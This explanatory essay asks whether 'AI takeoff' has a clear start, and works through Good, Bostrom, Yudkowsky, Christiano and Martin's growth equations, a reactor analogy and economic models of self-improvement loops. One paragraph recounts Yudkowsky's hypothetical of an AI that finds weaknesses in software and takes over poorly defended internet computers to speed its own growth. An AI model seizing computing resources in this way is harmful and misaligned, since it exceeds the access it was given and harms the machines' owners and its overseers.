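# Is "AI takeoff" a useful concept if it has no clear starting point?

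## What is an AI takeoff?

"AI takeoff" refers to the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who use the term usually expect AI itself to drive the change by doing a growing share of the research that produces better AI. The term comes from aviation, where a plane takes off at the moment its wheels leave the runway. It is much less clear that AI progress will have such a moment.

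In a 2020 online discussion, Ben Garfinkel, who worked on AI governance at Oxford, doubted that there would be a clearly distinct takeoff period that deserved more attention than the years around it, partly because AI may pass human ability in different areas at very different times. Sammy Martin, who had been drawing simple growth curves of AI progress, partly agreed. He replied that a takeoff need not have strict boundaries, and that its start has a precise meaning only for people who think self-improvement is something an AI either has or lacks. But he thought a takeoff would still warrant special attention, even if nobody could say when it began, because progress could become very rapid and the world could reach a state quite unlike the present one in a fairly short time.

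The dispute is over whether "AI takeoff" is a useful concept if it has no clear starting point. It is hard to settle partly because people have used "takeoff" to mean rather different things.

### The argument behind the word

An AI system's capability is what it can do and how well it does it. A system may write good software and fail at something a child finds easy, so it is a simplification to treat capability as a single quantity that can be plotted against time, as writers often do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes such machines as having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan in many domains. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

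The idea that machines might quickly go from human ability to far beyond it is about as old as electronic computing. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remarks on computers that learn and improve. Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser finds a more definite mechanism in a 1959 text by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been Turing's chief statistician in wartime codebreaking. Good named the mechanism in a paper that some writers date to 1965 and others to 1966.

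Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. He thought this desirable, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

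Good's argument gives a reason to think that better machines would follow, but it doesn't estimate how much better each generation would be or how long each would take to build. If every improvement made the next one much harder to find, the process could stall. Good also set the starting point of his explosion very high, at a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task, even though his reasoning depends only on its skill at designing other machines. A system that was excellent at AI research but bad at poetry could start the process just as well, and it might arrive much earlier.

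Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the current name for the loop Good described, in which AI helps develop more capable AI, which then contributes more. "Self" is used loosely, because the improved system may be a successor rather than an upgraded version of the same system. "Intelligence explosion" now usually means a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by RSI, often described as years of progress compressed into months.

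A loop of this kind can also be tiny. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the speed of takeoff, uses Google as an example. Suppose Google makes finding things on the internet 10% faster, and its own employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company then saves 0.05% of its working time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast as the last. Google is using its improved tools to improve them further, but the effect is too small for anyone to notice. Now suppose that Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, planned their meals and drove their cars, and that all of these got 10% better at once. The staff might become nearly 10% more productive, and the feedback would start to be noticeable. On this picture, Google was in the loop from the beginning rather than entering it at some point, and only the size of the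 loop's contribution changes.

### Where Bostrom put the start

Good named the intelligence explosion but gave no scheme for timing it. In the best-known scheme, Bostrom imagines a chart of the most advanced AI system's capability over time. A horizontal line marks the human baseline, which is what a representative adult can do with the information and technology available in a developed country. The line stays at about its 2014 level even if people become more capable. The takeoff begins when the capability curve reaches that line.

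The combined intellectual capability of present-day humanity is higher on the chart. The takeoff ends far above that level, at what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence. An AI that outdid every living scientist individually would be superintelligent in the ordinary sense but might still be well short of this endpoint. During the takeoff, the system may also pass what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which its further improvement comes mainly from its own work.

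By definition, then, a takeoff has a sharp start, when AI reaches the human baseline, but progress need not speed up at that point. Bostrom himself compares AI to a train that will probably rush straight through "Humanville Station", and a passenger who was not looking for the sign would miss it. When Martin wrote about an obvious start, he meant a bend in the curve, where the pace of progress suddenly changes. AI could pass the human baseline without speeding up, or it could accelerate sharply while still well short of it. Good's explosion would begin later than Bostrom's takeoff, because it requires a machine that surpasses the cleverest person, not just a representative one.

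Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last, and *Superintelligence* has three classes:

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Train experts, try different approaches in turn, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond with systems that already exist, with little time for analysis |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond what they had prepared in advance |

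Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable. The guide *Superintelligence 6* lays out his reasoning in ten steps and reports that its own author was not persuaded. According to the guide, the most disputed step concerns the period before the crossover, when people still do most of the work. The argument requires either that growth is already explosive in that period or that the crossover is near. This disagreement is about how long a takeoff lasts and does not change where Bostrom says it starts.

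### What else people have meant by it

By 2020, people who argued for a "slow" or a "fast" takeoff often meant different things by those terms. Matthew Barnett compiled the definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) because, when he asked people to spell out their terms, they repeatedly meant something different from what he had assumed. His own umbrella definition is the dynamics of the world associated with the development of powerful AI. This covers nearly everything anyone has meant by the word, but it has no beginning or end.

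Some definitions of takeoff concern a length of time, but even these differ in how they measure it. Bostrom's uses ordinary hours and years. Barnett reports that others prefer to measure it by the work needed to align AI systems, which means getting them to do what people intend. Tobias Baumann allows for economic or political time, which adjusts for how fast the economy or society is changing.

Other definitions concern the shape of the progress curve. Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as one would have expected by extrapolating past progress. He takes the idea from Katja Grace's work on technological discontinuities, which measures a sudden advance by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce it, so an advance that would have taken ten years is a ten-year discontinuity. Readers objected that a mathematically continuous curve can still be almost vertical,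 so "gradual" might be a better word. A more serious problem is that the answer depends on which past period one extrapolates from. Barnett points out that technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so a forecaster who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have underestimated progress in the nineteenth.

Another question is concentration, or whether one project gets far ahead of everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a "hard" takeoff, or "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. The economist Robin Hanson replied that AI progress was unlikely to be so uneven between projects. People have therefore classified Hanson's view as "slow takeoff". Barnett considers this a mistake because Hanson also argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double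 within months.

Hanson's view fits equally well in a fourth family of definitions, in which a takeoff is a change in the economy. Bostrom reports Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in earlier eras: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial society. Another speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also defined takeoff speed by doubling time. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A fast takeoff is one where this does not happen. Even a slow takeoff would be startling, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

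Christiano's two terms don't cover the case in which output never doubles in a single year. Barnett uses "no takeoff" for the belief that growth will not accelerate to a very high rate, perhaps above 30% a year, after AI arrives. He warns against confusing this with the belief that superintelligent computers will never exist. A takeoff in Bostrom's sense could therefore run from start to finish without any takeoff occurring by the economic measure.

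Not all of these definitions give a takeoff a starting date. A large discontinuity would provide one, and so would Christiano's first one-year doubling, although economists could identify that year only afterwards, when the change would be far along. Baumann's definition deliberately has no starting point. He would track the share of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems, rather than rely on moments when AI becomes "human-level" or "superintelligent", because he thought AI was likely to surpass people in some domains and not in others. This is close to Garfinkel's worry, but Baumann kept the word "takeoff" without requiring a threshold.

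### Onset, duration and smoothness

Arguments about takeoff often conflate when it starts, how long it lasts and how smoothly it goes. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI-safety textbook, clearly separates speed (how quickly capabilities improve) from continuity (how closely they follow a predictable path). A fast takeoff can be continuous if progress follows a pattern that people could have anticipated, and a slow one can be discontinuous if surprising breakthroughs interrupt it. But writers use the speed labels differently. CeSIA describes a slow takeoff as gradual improvement over months or years, a span that Bostrom calls moderate.

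The textbook is less consistent about when a takeoff starts. It describes takeoff speed as how quickly AI systems become dramatically more powerful than they are today, and a few lines later as what happens after the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale. A takeoff is already under way by definition if it starts from today, but it could be a long way off if it starts when transformative AI arrives. A reader could finish the chapter without noticing the difference, because it hardly matters for comparing a gradual rise with a sudden one.

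A vague starting point makes it harder to measure how long a takeoff lasted, and the problem is more serious for short takeoffs. Suppose two historians disagree by two years about when a takeoff began. If it lasted forty years, they will still agree that it was slow in Bostrom's sense. If it lasted six months, their disagreement is four times as long as the takeoff itself.

The smoothness of a takeoff also affects how easily people can date its start. A sudden jump would give everyone an obvious date. Without a jump, people can still choose a threshold, such as the human baseline, and date the start to when AI crosses it. A perfectly smooth takeoff may therefore have an exact start under one definition and none under another.

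The onset of a takeoff is the moment or stretch of time at which it begins. Defining the onset is different from forecasting its date. Someone who expects takeoff in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2050 disagree about timelines, but they may agree completely about what would count as the start. Garfinkel and Martin disagreed about that definition, and their disagreement would remain even for an observer who had the full record of AI progress, past and future. Martin thought the answer depended on how self-improvement works.

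## When does self-improvement give a takeoff an exact start?

Martin illustrated his reply to Garfinkel with a graph of imagined futures. On one curve, AI capability climbs steadily until the slope suddenly jumps, which gives the takeoff a clear start. Another curve also ends up very steep, but it bends upward so gradually that the change has no clear starting point.

Martin attributed the difference to recursive self-improvement (RSI). If RSI is all-or-nothing, an AI either cannot usefully improve itself or can do so fully, with almost nothing in between, and the takeoff starts when some AI gains the ability. If RSI is graded, AI's contribution to its own improvement rises gradually. In June 2020 he also published a small mathematical model of takeoff, which can be used to test numerically his claim that only all-or-nothing RSI gives an exact start. The claim mostly holds, although the exactness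 of the start is also a matter of degree.

### What happens when the loop closes

The best-known argument for an abrupt takeoff is about feedback. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained it with a bond. A bondholder who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so the total received grows linearly (y = m·t, where m is the yearly interest). If the bondholder buys more bonds with the interest instead, it compounds and the total grows exponentially (dy/dt = m·y). The bonds are equally good in both cases, and the growth differs only because the output goes back into the process.

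Yudkowsky then did the same with computer chips. Computers had been getting exponentially faster while the brains of the engineers designing them ran at a constant speed, so he wrote computer speed as e^t, where t is the time the engineers have spent working. If the engineers ran on the computers they were designing, faster computers would give them more working time per calendar year. If y is the working time they have experienced and t is now calendar time, the equation becomes dy/dt = e^y, and its solution goes to infinity at a definite moment.

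The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recounts a version with easier arithmetic, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems then produce the next doubling. They now think twice as fast, so it takes them one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. An infinite value means that the equation must stop describing reality before the four years are up.

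Yudkowsky drew a qualitative conclusion from his equation and did not claim that AI would follow it exactly. He expected that when the output of a long chain of improvements feeds back into its start, the process would either peter out quickly, because each improvement fails to produce further ones, or "go FOOM". A gentler takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He called this narrow range the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought AI was unlikely to fall within it.

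One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that m in the bond equation can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate fast from slow. Another asked how he could think a six-month takeoff unlikely when he also denied that anyone could calculate the trajectory. Yudkowsky answered that calculating a trajectory and judging an outcome unlikely are different problems. An astronomer may be unable to predict exactly where an asteroid will go but still be able to estimate how small a region it must pass through to hit the Earth. In his view, the range of speeds that people would experience as gradual is a similarly small target.

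The target may be bigger than he thought. Ord points out that each round of self-improvement takes time, because somebody or something has to design, build and test the next system. If that time cannot shrink towards zero, growth can keep accelerating faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity, and Ord regards this as the default. The modelling in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also suggests something in between, with a significant extra acceleration at about the time AI surpasses top human scientists and engineers. Growth can stay finite and still be far too fast for people to follow, so neither result removes the worry about speed.

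Even if Yudkowsky was right that closed loops either fizzle or explode, this would date the takeoff only if the loop closed at a particular moment. A reader, Tim Tyler, repeatedly told him that the loop was already closed because chip engineers used computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another 2008 essay, Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment to test this. It asks how much later Intel's next generation of chips would arrive if its engineers had to work with computers from 1998, and how much sooner if they had computers from 2018, sealed in boxes so that they couldn't learn from the design. Yudkowsky didn't work at Intel and said he couldn't answer. It is a good test, but its answer is a matter of degree. The engineers might be 5% or 50% slower with the old machines, and neither number would show that the loop was simply open or closed.

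The same difficulty came up in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Yudkowsky explained there that "adding a recursion" means taking a relation y = F(t) and rewriting it as dy/dt = F(y). A reader objected that an equation either has this form or it doesn't, so it was unclear how Yudkowsky could call Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who built tools partly to help build better tools, "not recursive enough". That phrase implies that recursion comes in degrees.

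Yudkowsky's own forecast also left the start unclear. He expected the real explosion when an AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do, which means being able to rewrite a standard AI textbook as well as its own source code. But he added that the AI might reach this point as part of a cascade that had started at a more primitive level. A historian who accepted the forecast could date the takeoff to the start of the cascade or to the point when the AI could rewrite the textbook.

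### From a switch to a dial

Yudkowsky's chip equation has no term for help from anyone outside the loop. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains an equation that has one:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, whether it comes from people or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The system improves twice as fast if the effort doubles, and half as fast if improvements become twice as hard to find.

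Martin (2020), in *Modelling Continuous Progress*, turned this into something he could run on a computer. Write I for the system's intelligence and c for the effort that the outside world puts in, which he assumed to be constant. He also assumed, as Yudkowsky had, that computing speed is a fair stand-in for intelligence and that it grows exponentially. Constant effort produces exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as the system improves, in proportion to 1/I. Dividing c by 1/I gives the equation for a world without RSI:

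dI/dt = c·I

When RSI arrives, the system adds its own intelligence to the outside effort, so the effort becomes c + I:

dI/dt = (c + I)·I

Once I is much larger than c, this is close to dI/dt = I², whose solution reaches infinity in finite time. In the all-or-nothing story, growth follows the slow equation until AGI appears and the fast one afterwards. The modeller switches equations on a chosen date, and the equations themselves don't explain why the change should be sudden.

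Martin wanted a model that could also represent Christiano's view, in which the change has no such date. Christiano accepted that powerful AI would help to develop better AI and that this would lead to runaway growth. But he expected AI that "radically accelerates" AI development to come after AI that significantly accelerates it, and that in turn to come after AI that slightly accelerates it. Martin therefore added a fraction, f(I), for how much of its intelligence the system can usefully apply to its own improvement:

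dI/dt = (c + f(I)·I)·I

At f = 0 this is the equation without RSI, and at f = 1 it is the equation with full RSI. Between them, Martin let f follow a logistic curve, the S-shape that often describes how a technology goes from barely working to working well:

f(I) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d·(I − I_AGI)))

I_AGI is the level of intelligence that counts as AGI, and f is exactly one half there. The number d sets how abruptly f rises. If d is infinite, f jumps from 0 to 1 at I_AGI and the all-or-nothing story returns. A small d spreads the rise over a wide range of intelligence. (At d = 0 the formula would fix f at one half for ever. Martin wanted this case to mean no RSI at all, so he set f to 0 by hand.)

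### Three ways to date the same takeoff

To illustrate the effect on the starting date, suppose that c = 1, the system begins at I = 1, and AGI is at I = 8. These numbers are only illustrative, and the unit of time doesn't correspond to years or any other calendar unit.

Three historians could agree on every fact about this world but disagree about what counts as the start of the takeoff. The first uses a 10% test, which dates the start to when the system's proportional growth (its rate of change divided by its current level) first exceeds the old rate c by 10%. The second uses a doubling test and waits until proportional growth is twice c. At that point the system contributes as much effort as the outside world does, so this is also Bostrom's crossover. The third uses an AGI test and waits until I reaches 8.

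| Event | Step function | d = 2 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth 10% above c | 2.08 | 1.78 | 0.68 |
| Growth twice c | 2.08 | 1.91 | 1.38 |
| I reaches I_AGI | 2.08 | 1.95 | 1.53 |
| I becomes infinite | 2.20 | 2.07 | 1.66 |

With a step function, the system follows I = e^t until it reaches 8 at t = ln 8, or about 2.08. Its rate of change then jumps from 8 to 72. All three historians choose this moment, Martin's obvious start, and so would a fourth who used a 50% or fivefold test.

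With d = 0.5, the tests no longer agree. Each still gives an exact date, but the dates range from 0.68 to 1.53, and the takeoff is over by 1.66. It lasts about 0.98 units of time by the 10% test and about 0.13 by the AGI test, so one historian thinks it took seven times as long as the other does. The historians can't settle the matter by looking for the moment when self-improvement first made any difference, because a logistic curve never reaches zero. The system already grows 3% faster than c at t = 0, and it would have had some small advantage at any earlier time.

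The column for d = 2 complicates Martin's claim. RSI is still graded there, because f rises smoothly with no jump, but the three dates fall within 0.17 of each other. That is close enough to give a rough date for the start of the takeoff. As d increases, the dates move closer together until they coincide. So a graded takeoff can have a fairly precise start, but f must rise quickly relative to the precision people need.

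The table also shows the graded takeoffs arriving earlier, because AI that helps a little speeds up the development of more helpful AI. Martin reported the same result. In his runs, AGI came at about t = 1.5 for d = 0.5 but only after t = 2 for the step. Christiano had similarly written that a slow takeoff seems to mean a larger impact, sooner. In their written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky objected that this framing treats the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable as fixed and the same for both sides. His objection applies to the table too, because every column places AGI at the same level and assumes that outside effort works equally well. Someone who expects an abrupt takeoff may also expect AGI to need less progress than Christiano does.

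Martin also applied the model to economic growth, to see whether a smooth takeoff would meet Christiano's definition of a slow one, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. He set s, a multiplier for the power of RSI, to 5 and I_AGI to 3. He then scaled the time axis so that the economy without RSI doubled about every 23 years, an assumption he called irresponsible. When RSI came in smoothly, the economy doubled in nine years, then in four, then in about one. When it came in abruptly, the economy kept its 23-year pace until the switch and then doubled in about a year. These figures came from the second set of parameters he tried, so they aren't a forecast, but they show that the same loop can produce a slow or a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, depending only on how suddenly the loop starts to matter.

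The multiplier also reveals another gap in Martin's claim, because an obvious start depends on how much the switch adds as well as on how suddenly it flips. If RSI is weak in the earlier illustration with a step function, with s = 0.1, proportional growth rises from 1 to 1.8 at AGI. The curve still bends sharply at t = 2.08, which satisfies the historians who use the 10% test and the AGI test, but the one who waits for growth to double has to wait until t = 2.20. With an even weaker loop, the bend would still be mathematically exact, but nobody would notice it in the world.

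An AI's progress can also speed up sharply without RSI switching on at that moment. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios in *Hard Takeoff*, an AI runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then looks for weaknesses in ordinary software and takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky guessed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make such an AI improve itself only ten times as fast, but even this would be a large jump. The takeoff in this story clearly starts on the day the AI acquires the hardware, although it was already improving itself before then.

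### What the equation leaves out

Martin called his model very oversimplified, and some of the simplifications bear on the starting date more than others.

The most important simplification is treating capability as a single number. An AI that wrote excellent code but chose its experiments badly would be well past I_AGI in one respect and well short of it in another, so the AGI test would have no single answer.

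Even if researchers agreed on which of two systems was more capable, they would still have to decide what numbers to give them. Ord uses chess as an example. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the odds themselves have grown exponentially. A change of scale like this wouldn't move a sharp bend, so if the historians had recorded the logarithm of I, the step function would still produce its bend at 2.08. The dates from the growth tests would move, because exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on the other, and "twice the usual proportional growth" no longer means the same thing. The all-or-nothing picture therefore has a real advantage over a percentage threshold, because a jump in the slope doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

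The model also assumes that a system becomes easier to improve (its recalcitrance falls) as it gets better, so it has no diminishing returns. Martin inferred this from exponential progress, assuming that the effort behind it was constant. But Ord notes that keeping Moore's Law going has required more and more labour and capital. If chips improved exponentially only because companies kept hiring more engineers, there is much less reason to think that recalcitrance was falling.

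Martin acknowledged the problem in *Mathematical Models of Progress*, a 2021 online discussion, and suggested dividing f by I to cover people who expect improvements to get harder to find. The system's contribution to proportional growth then levels off instead of climbing for ever, and the takeoff becomes a shift from one exponential rate to a faster one. In the illustration with d = 0.5, the 10% test now gives a start at about 1.22 and the AGI test at about 1.87. Growth approaches twice c but never reaches it, so the historian who uses the doubling test would have to say that no takeoff ever happened, even though AI has become vastly superhuman and progress runs at almost double its former speed.

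The equation also lets I rise forever, but real systems have ceilings. A comment in the discussion *Why AI May Not Foom* points out that a program already running at 25% of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. Ord adds limits on training data, on the current type of chip and on neural networks as a design. A ceiling mostly affects how a takeoff ends rather than how it begins, unless it is so low that the process stalls before anyone would call it a takeoff.

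Delays matter more at the start. In the equation, every gain in intelligence immediately speeds up the next one. Ord estimates that a real cycle of self-improvement could take seconds if an AI is rewriting the software that surrounds it, months if it is improving the main stage of training, and decades if it is designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. Even if RSI were all-or-nothing, there could be two sensible dates for the start. For example, an AI might gain the full ability to design its own successor in March, and the successor might finish training in September.

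### Is there a switch?

The model can represent either view of RSI, but it contains no evidence about which value of d is realistic. People who expect an abrupt change have given reasons that don't come from the model.

One reason is that AGI may depend on a few decisive insights. Martin thought this question was the root of the disagreement between Christiano and the researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. If an AI can't do research at all until a handful of ideas are combined, having most of them may be worth very little. A participant in *Mathematical Models of Progress* compared this to nuclear fission. A chart of the fissions that people caused each year would sit near zero until 1942, when the first reactor went critical in Chicago, and would be almost vertical by the first bomb test in 1945. None of the thousands of small advances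 that scientists made before 1942 would have appeared on it. The same participant argued that an AI agent that costs more than it produces leaves no surplus to reinvest, so there may be little feedback until agents break even.

Another reason comes from human evolution. Yudkowsky says humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and their brains have broadly similar anatomy, but only humans build power stations. This made him suspect a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once its last gear is fitted. In 2008 he called this only a light suggestion. The two lineages had been separate long enough for many adaptations to accumulate, so the difference might come from a long series of changes rather than one final change.

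Christiano replied that if engineers can do something well this year, they could usually have done it a little less well slightly earlier, because most technologies combine many small inventions and still work somewhat without a few of them. Martin gave firearms as an example. The arquebus of the fifteenth century was slower to fire than a crossbow and much less accurate, but it was easier to use and did more damage, so it was useful long before the rifle. Christiano also thought that the chimpanzee comparison was misleading. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so it is not very surprising that a fairly small change could make their relatives much better at both. AI companies, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage, so they are likely to make the easy improvements along the way.

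Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful system would have predecessors. In his exchange with Christiano, he said that a nuclear pile had been almost critical about an hour before the first critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. He accepted that a predecessor might contain 95% of the technology, but said it did not follow that it would have even 10% of the impact. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, added rather little to existing AI techniques by his account, but it still broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

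However, I_AGI and d describe only how much a system helps with AI research, not its wider impact on the world. A predecessor with 95% of the right components that contributes nothing to research would support Yudkowsky's view, and one that contributes a little would support Christiano's. Systems that contribute a little already exist. Ord lists AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016, AI that designed a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022, and more recent systems that write code for new AI models and run experiments to improve them. He uses "RSI" for the whole range, from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. Ord's examples contradict the strictest version of the all-or-nothing view, in which AI contributes nothing until it can contribute everything.

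A less strict version does fit them. AI might help slightly for many years and then, within a short time, become able to do nearly everything. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments for such a large jump and finds none convincing enough to raise the odds above the very low rate for technologies in general, though it treats the question as open. Early contributions are weak evidence either way. In the illustration with d = 2, an AI at I = 5 speeds up its own growth by about 1%, and a careful observer might well conclude that self-improvement was real, gradual and unimportant. That would be correct at t = 1.6, but by t = 1.95 the system would be growing five times as fast as outside effort alone could make it grow.

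## Can gradual self-improvement still cross an exact threshold?

A quantity that changes smoothly can still pass an exact critical value. Builders add uranium to a nuclear reactor a little at a time, but the reactor becomes self-sustaining when each fission causes, on average, one more. AI's help with AI research could rise just as gradually and still pass a critical level on a particular day. Martin argued that a takeoff has an exact start only if self-improvement is all-or-nothing, but gradual self-improvement could give it one too.

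### The reactor comparison

Yudkowsky began comparing self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction in about 2006. He later used the example of the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reactor contained 45,000 graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and uranium dioxide, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a retelling on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote.

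The behavior of such a pile depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At 0.9994, any burst of neutrons dies away. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes he let it run, increasing about 16,000-fold. Yudkowsky pointed out that adding one more uranium brick, or pulling a control rod out by another foot, could raise the factor from 0.9994 to 1.0006. Anyone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have been in serious danger.

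The pile shows that a gradual process can have an exact threshold. But Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact, and Fermi could measure how close the pile was to its threshold, while nobody has a comparable instrument for AI research. Below the threshold, stray neutrons set off short chains of fissions, and the neutron count settles at 1/(1 − m) times what the stray neutrons alone would give, where m is the multiplication factor. That is 10 times at m = 0.9 and 100 times at m = 0.99, so physicists could watch the count climb as the pile grew and calculate when it would go critical.

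The neutrons also leave the pile mostly unchanged, but an AI that does AI research changes the process that determines how much further improvement follows. So its multiplication factor could rise through its own work or fall as the easy discoveries run out.

### Who does most of the work?

Bostrom's crossover, after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work, is one candidate for an exact threshold. In the simplest version, the system's capability a grows at the rate

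da/dt = h + k·a

where h is the work people do and k·a is the work the system does. If a starts at zero, the solution is a = (h/k)·(e^(kt) − 1). The two contributions are equal when e^(kt) = 2, which happens at time ln 2/k. If k is 10% a year, the crossover comes after 6.9 years.

The slope of the curve is h·e^(kt), so at the crossover it is only twice its initial value. A year earlier it was 1.81 times the initial value, and a year later it is 2.21 times. The slope rises by the same 10.5% every year, before and after the crossover, so nobody could find the crossover date by looking at the curve. They would need separate records of what people and the AI had contributed.

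The date also depends on how much work people do. Suppose h grows exponentially because companies keep hiring. If h grows at least twice as fast as k, the AI's contribution never catches up with the human one. The AI could still become far more capable than any person, so Bostrom's takeoff could run from start to finish without a crossover.

Adding up the contributions of people and AI may not make sense. If people choose the experiments and AI writes the code, and neither is useful without the other, there may be no fact about who did most of the work. Economists often multiply the inputs instead, which leads to a different threshold.

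### When does a research loop speed itself up?

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let H be the amount of human research, and let s be AI's share of the research effort, meaning that 1% more AI labour raises total effort by s × 1%. (In Martin's model, s stood for something else.) The proportional growth of A is then

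growth = constant × A^(−β) × (H^(1−s) × A^s)^λ

The bracket is the total research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises. If H and s stay fixed, collecting the powers of A gives

growth ∝ A^(λs − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises only if λs is greater than β, which means that AI's share, s, must be greater than β/λ. The inverse, λ/β, is the returns ratio, the number of times research output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. AI's share must therefore exceed 1 divided by the returns ratio.

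The table shows three cases, with λ = 1 for simplicity. The last two columns give the change in the growth rate each time A doubles.

| Returns ratio | AI share needed | Change if AI's share is 50% | Change if AI's share is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | −11% | +26% |
| 1.2 | 83% | −21% | +12% |
| 0.8 | 125% | −41% | −16% |

With a ratio of 0.8, AI would need to do more than all of the research to cross the threshold, which is impossible. Even in a lab with no human researchers, software progress would slow down unless the lab kept adding chips.

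With a ratio of 1.5 or 1.2, the threshold is as exact as a reactor's, and s can rise towards it at any speed, however slow. But very little changes at the threshold itself. With a ratio of 1.5, growth slows by about 1% each time A doubles if the share is 65%, and speeds up by about 1% if the share is 68%.

Growth can also speed up well before AI's share reaches the threshold. If human research grows at a steady rate n, the growth of A settles at n·λ(1 − s)/(β − λs). With a returns ratio of 1.5, that is 1.5n when AI does nothing, 3n when its share is 50%, and 6n when its share is 60%. At 60%, software would be improving four times as fast as it did without AI, with the loop still below the threshold. The loop amplifies the supply of new staff much as a pile approaching criticality multiplies an outside supply of neutrons more and more strongly.

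Even a lab that stopped hiring could speed up temporarily if s rose. If AI supplies more labour than people do, giving it a larger share of the work increases the total research effort. Growth would start to slow again if the share stopped rising before reaching the threshold.

### Are the loops strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI development has passed this point. It represents AI research as a network, with an arrow from each input to whatever it helps to produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the strength of that loop, and adding up the strengths of all the loops gives the total. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even if outside inputs such as staff or chips don't grow. The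 paper calls this a self-sustaining acceleration and avoids using "RSI" as a technical term, because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation.

To apply this to real AI companies, they rearrange the condition into three factors, whose product must be above 1:

- the returns ratio;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

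The second and third factors multiplied together do the same job as s in the equation above.

They put the returns ratio at about 1, because estimates suggest that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while staff and experimental computing power also roughly tripled. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. A 1% improvement in algorithms appears to add about 0.065 ECI points. There is almost no direct evidence on how much capability raises research effort, so they calculate how large the effect would have to be for the acceleration to sustain itself. Each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

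Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough comparison with what AI has done so far. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have more recently reported getting four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. On these numbers, the product of the three factors is just under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

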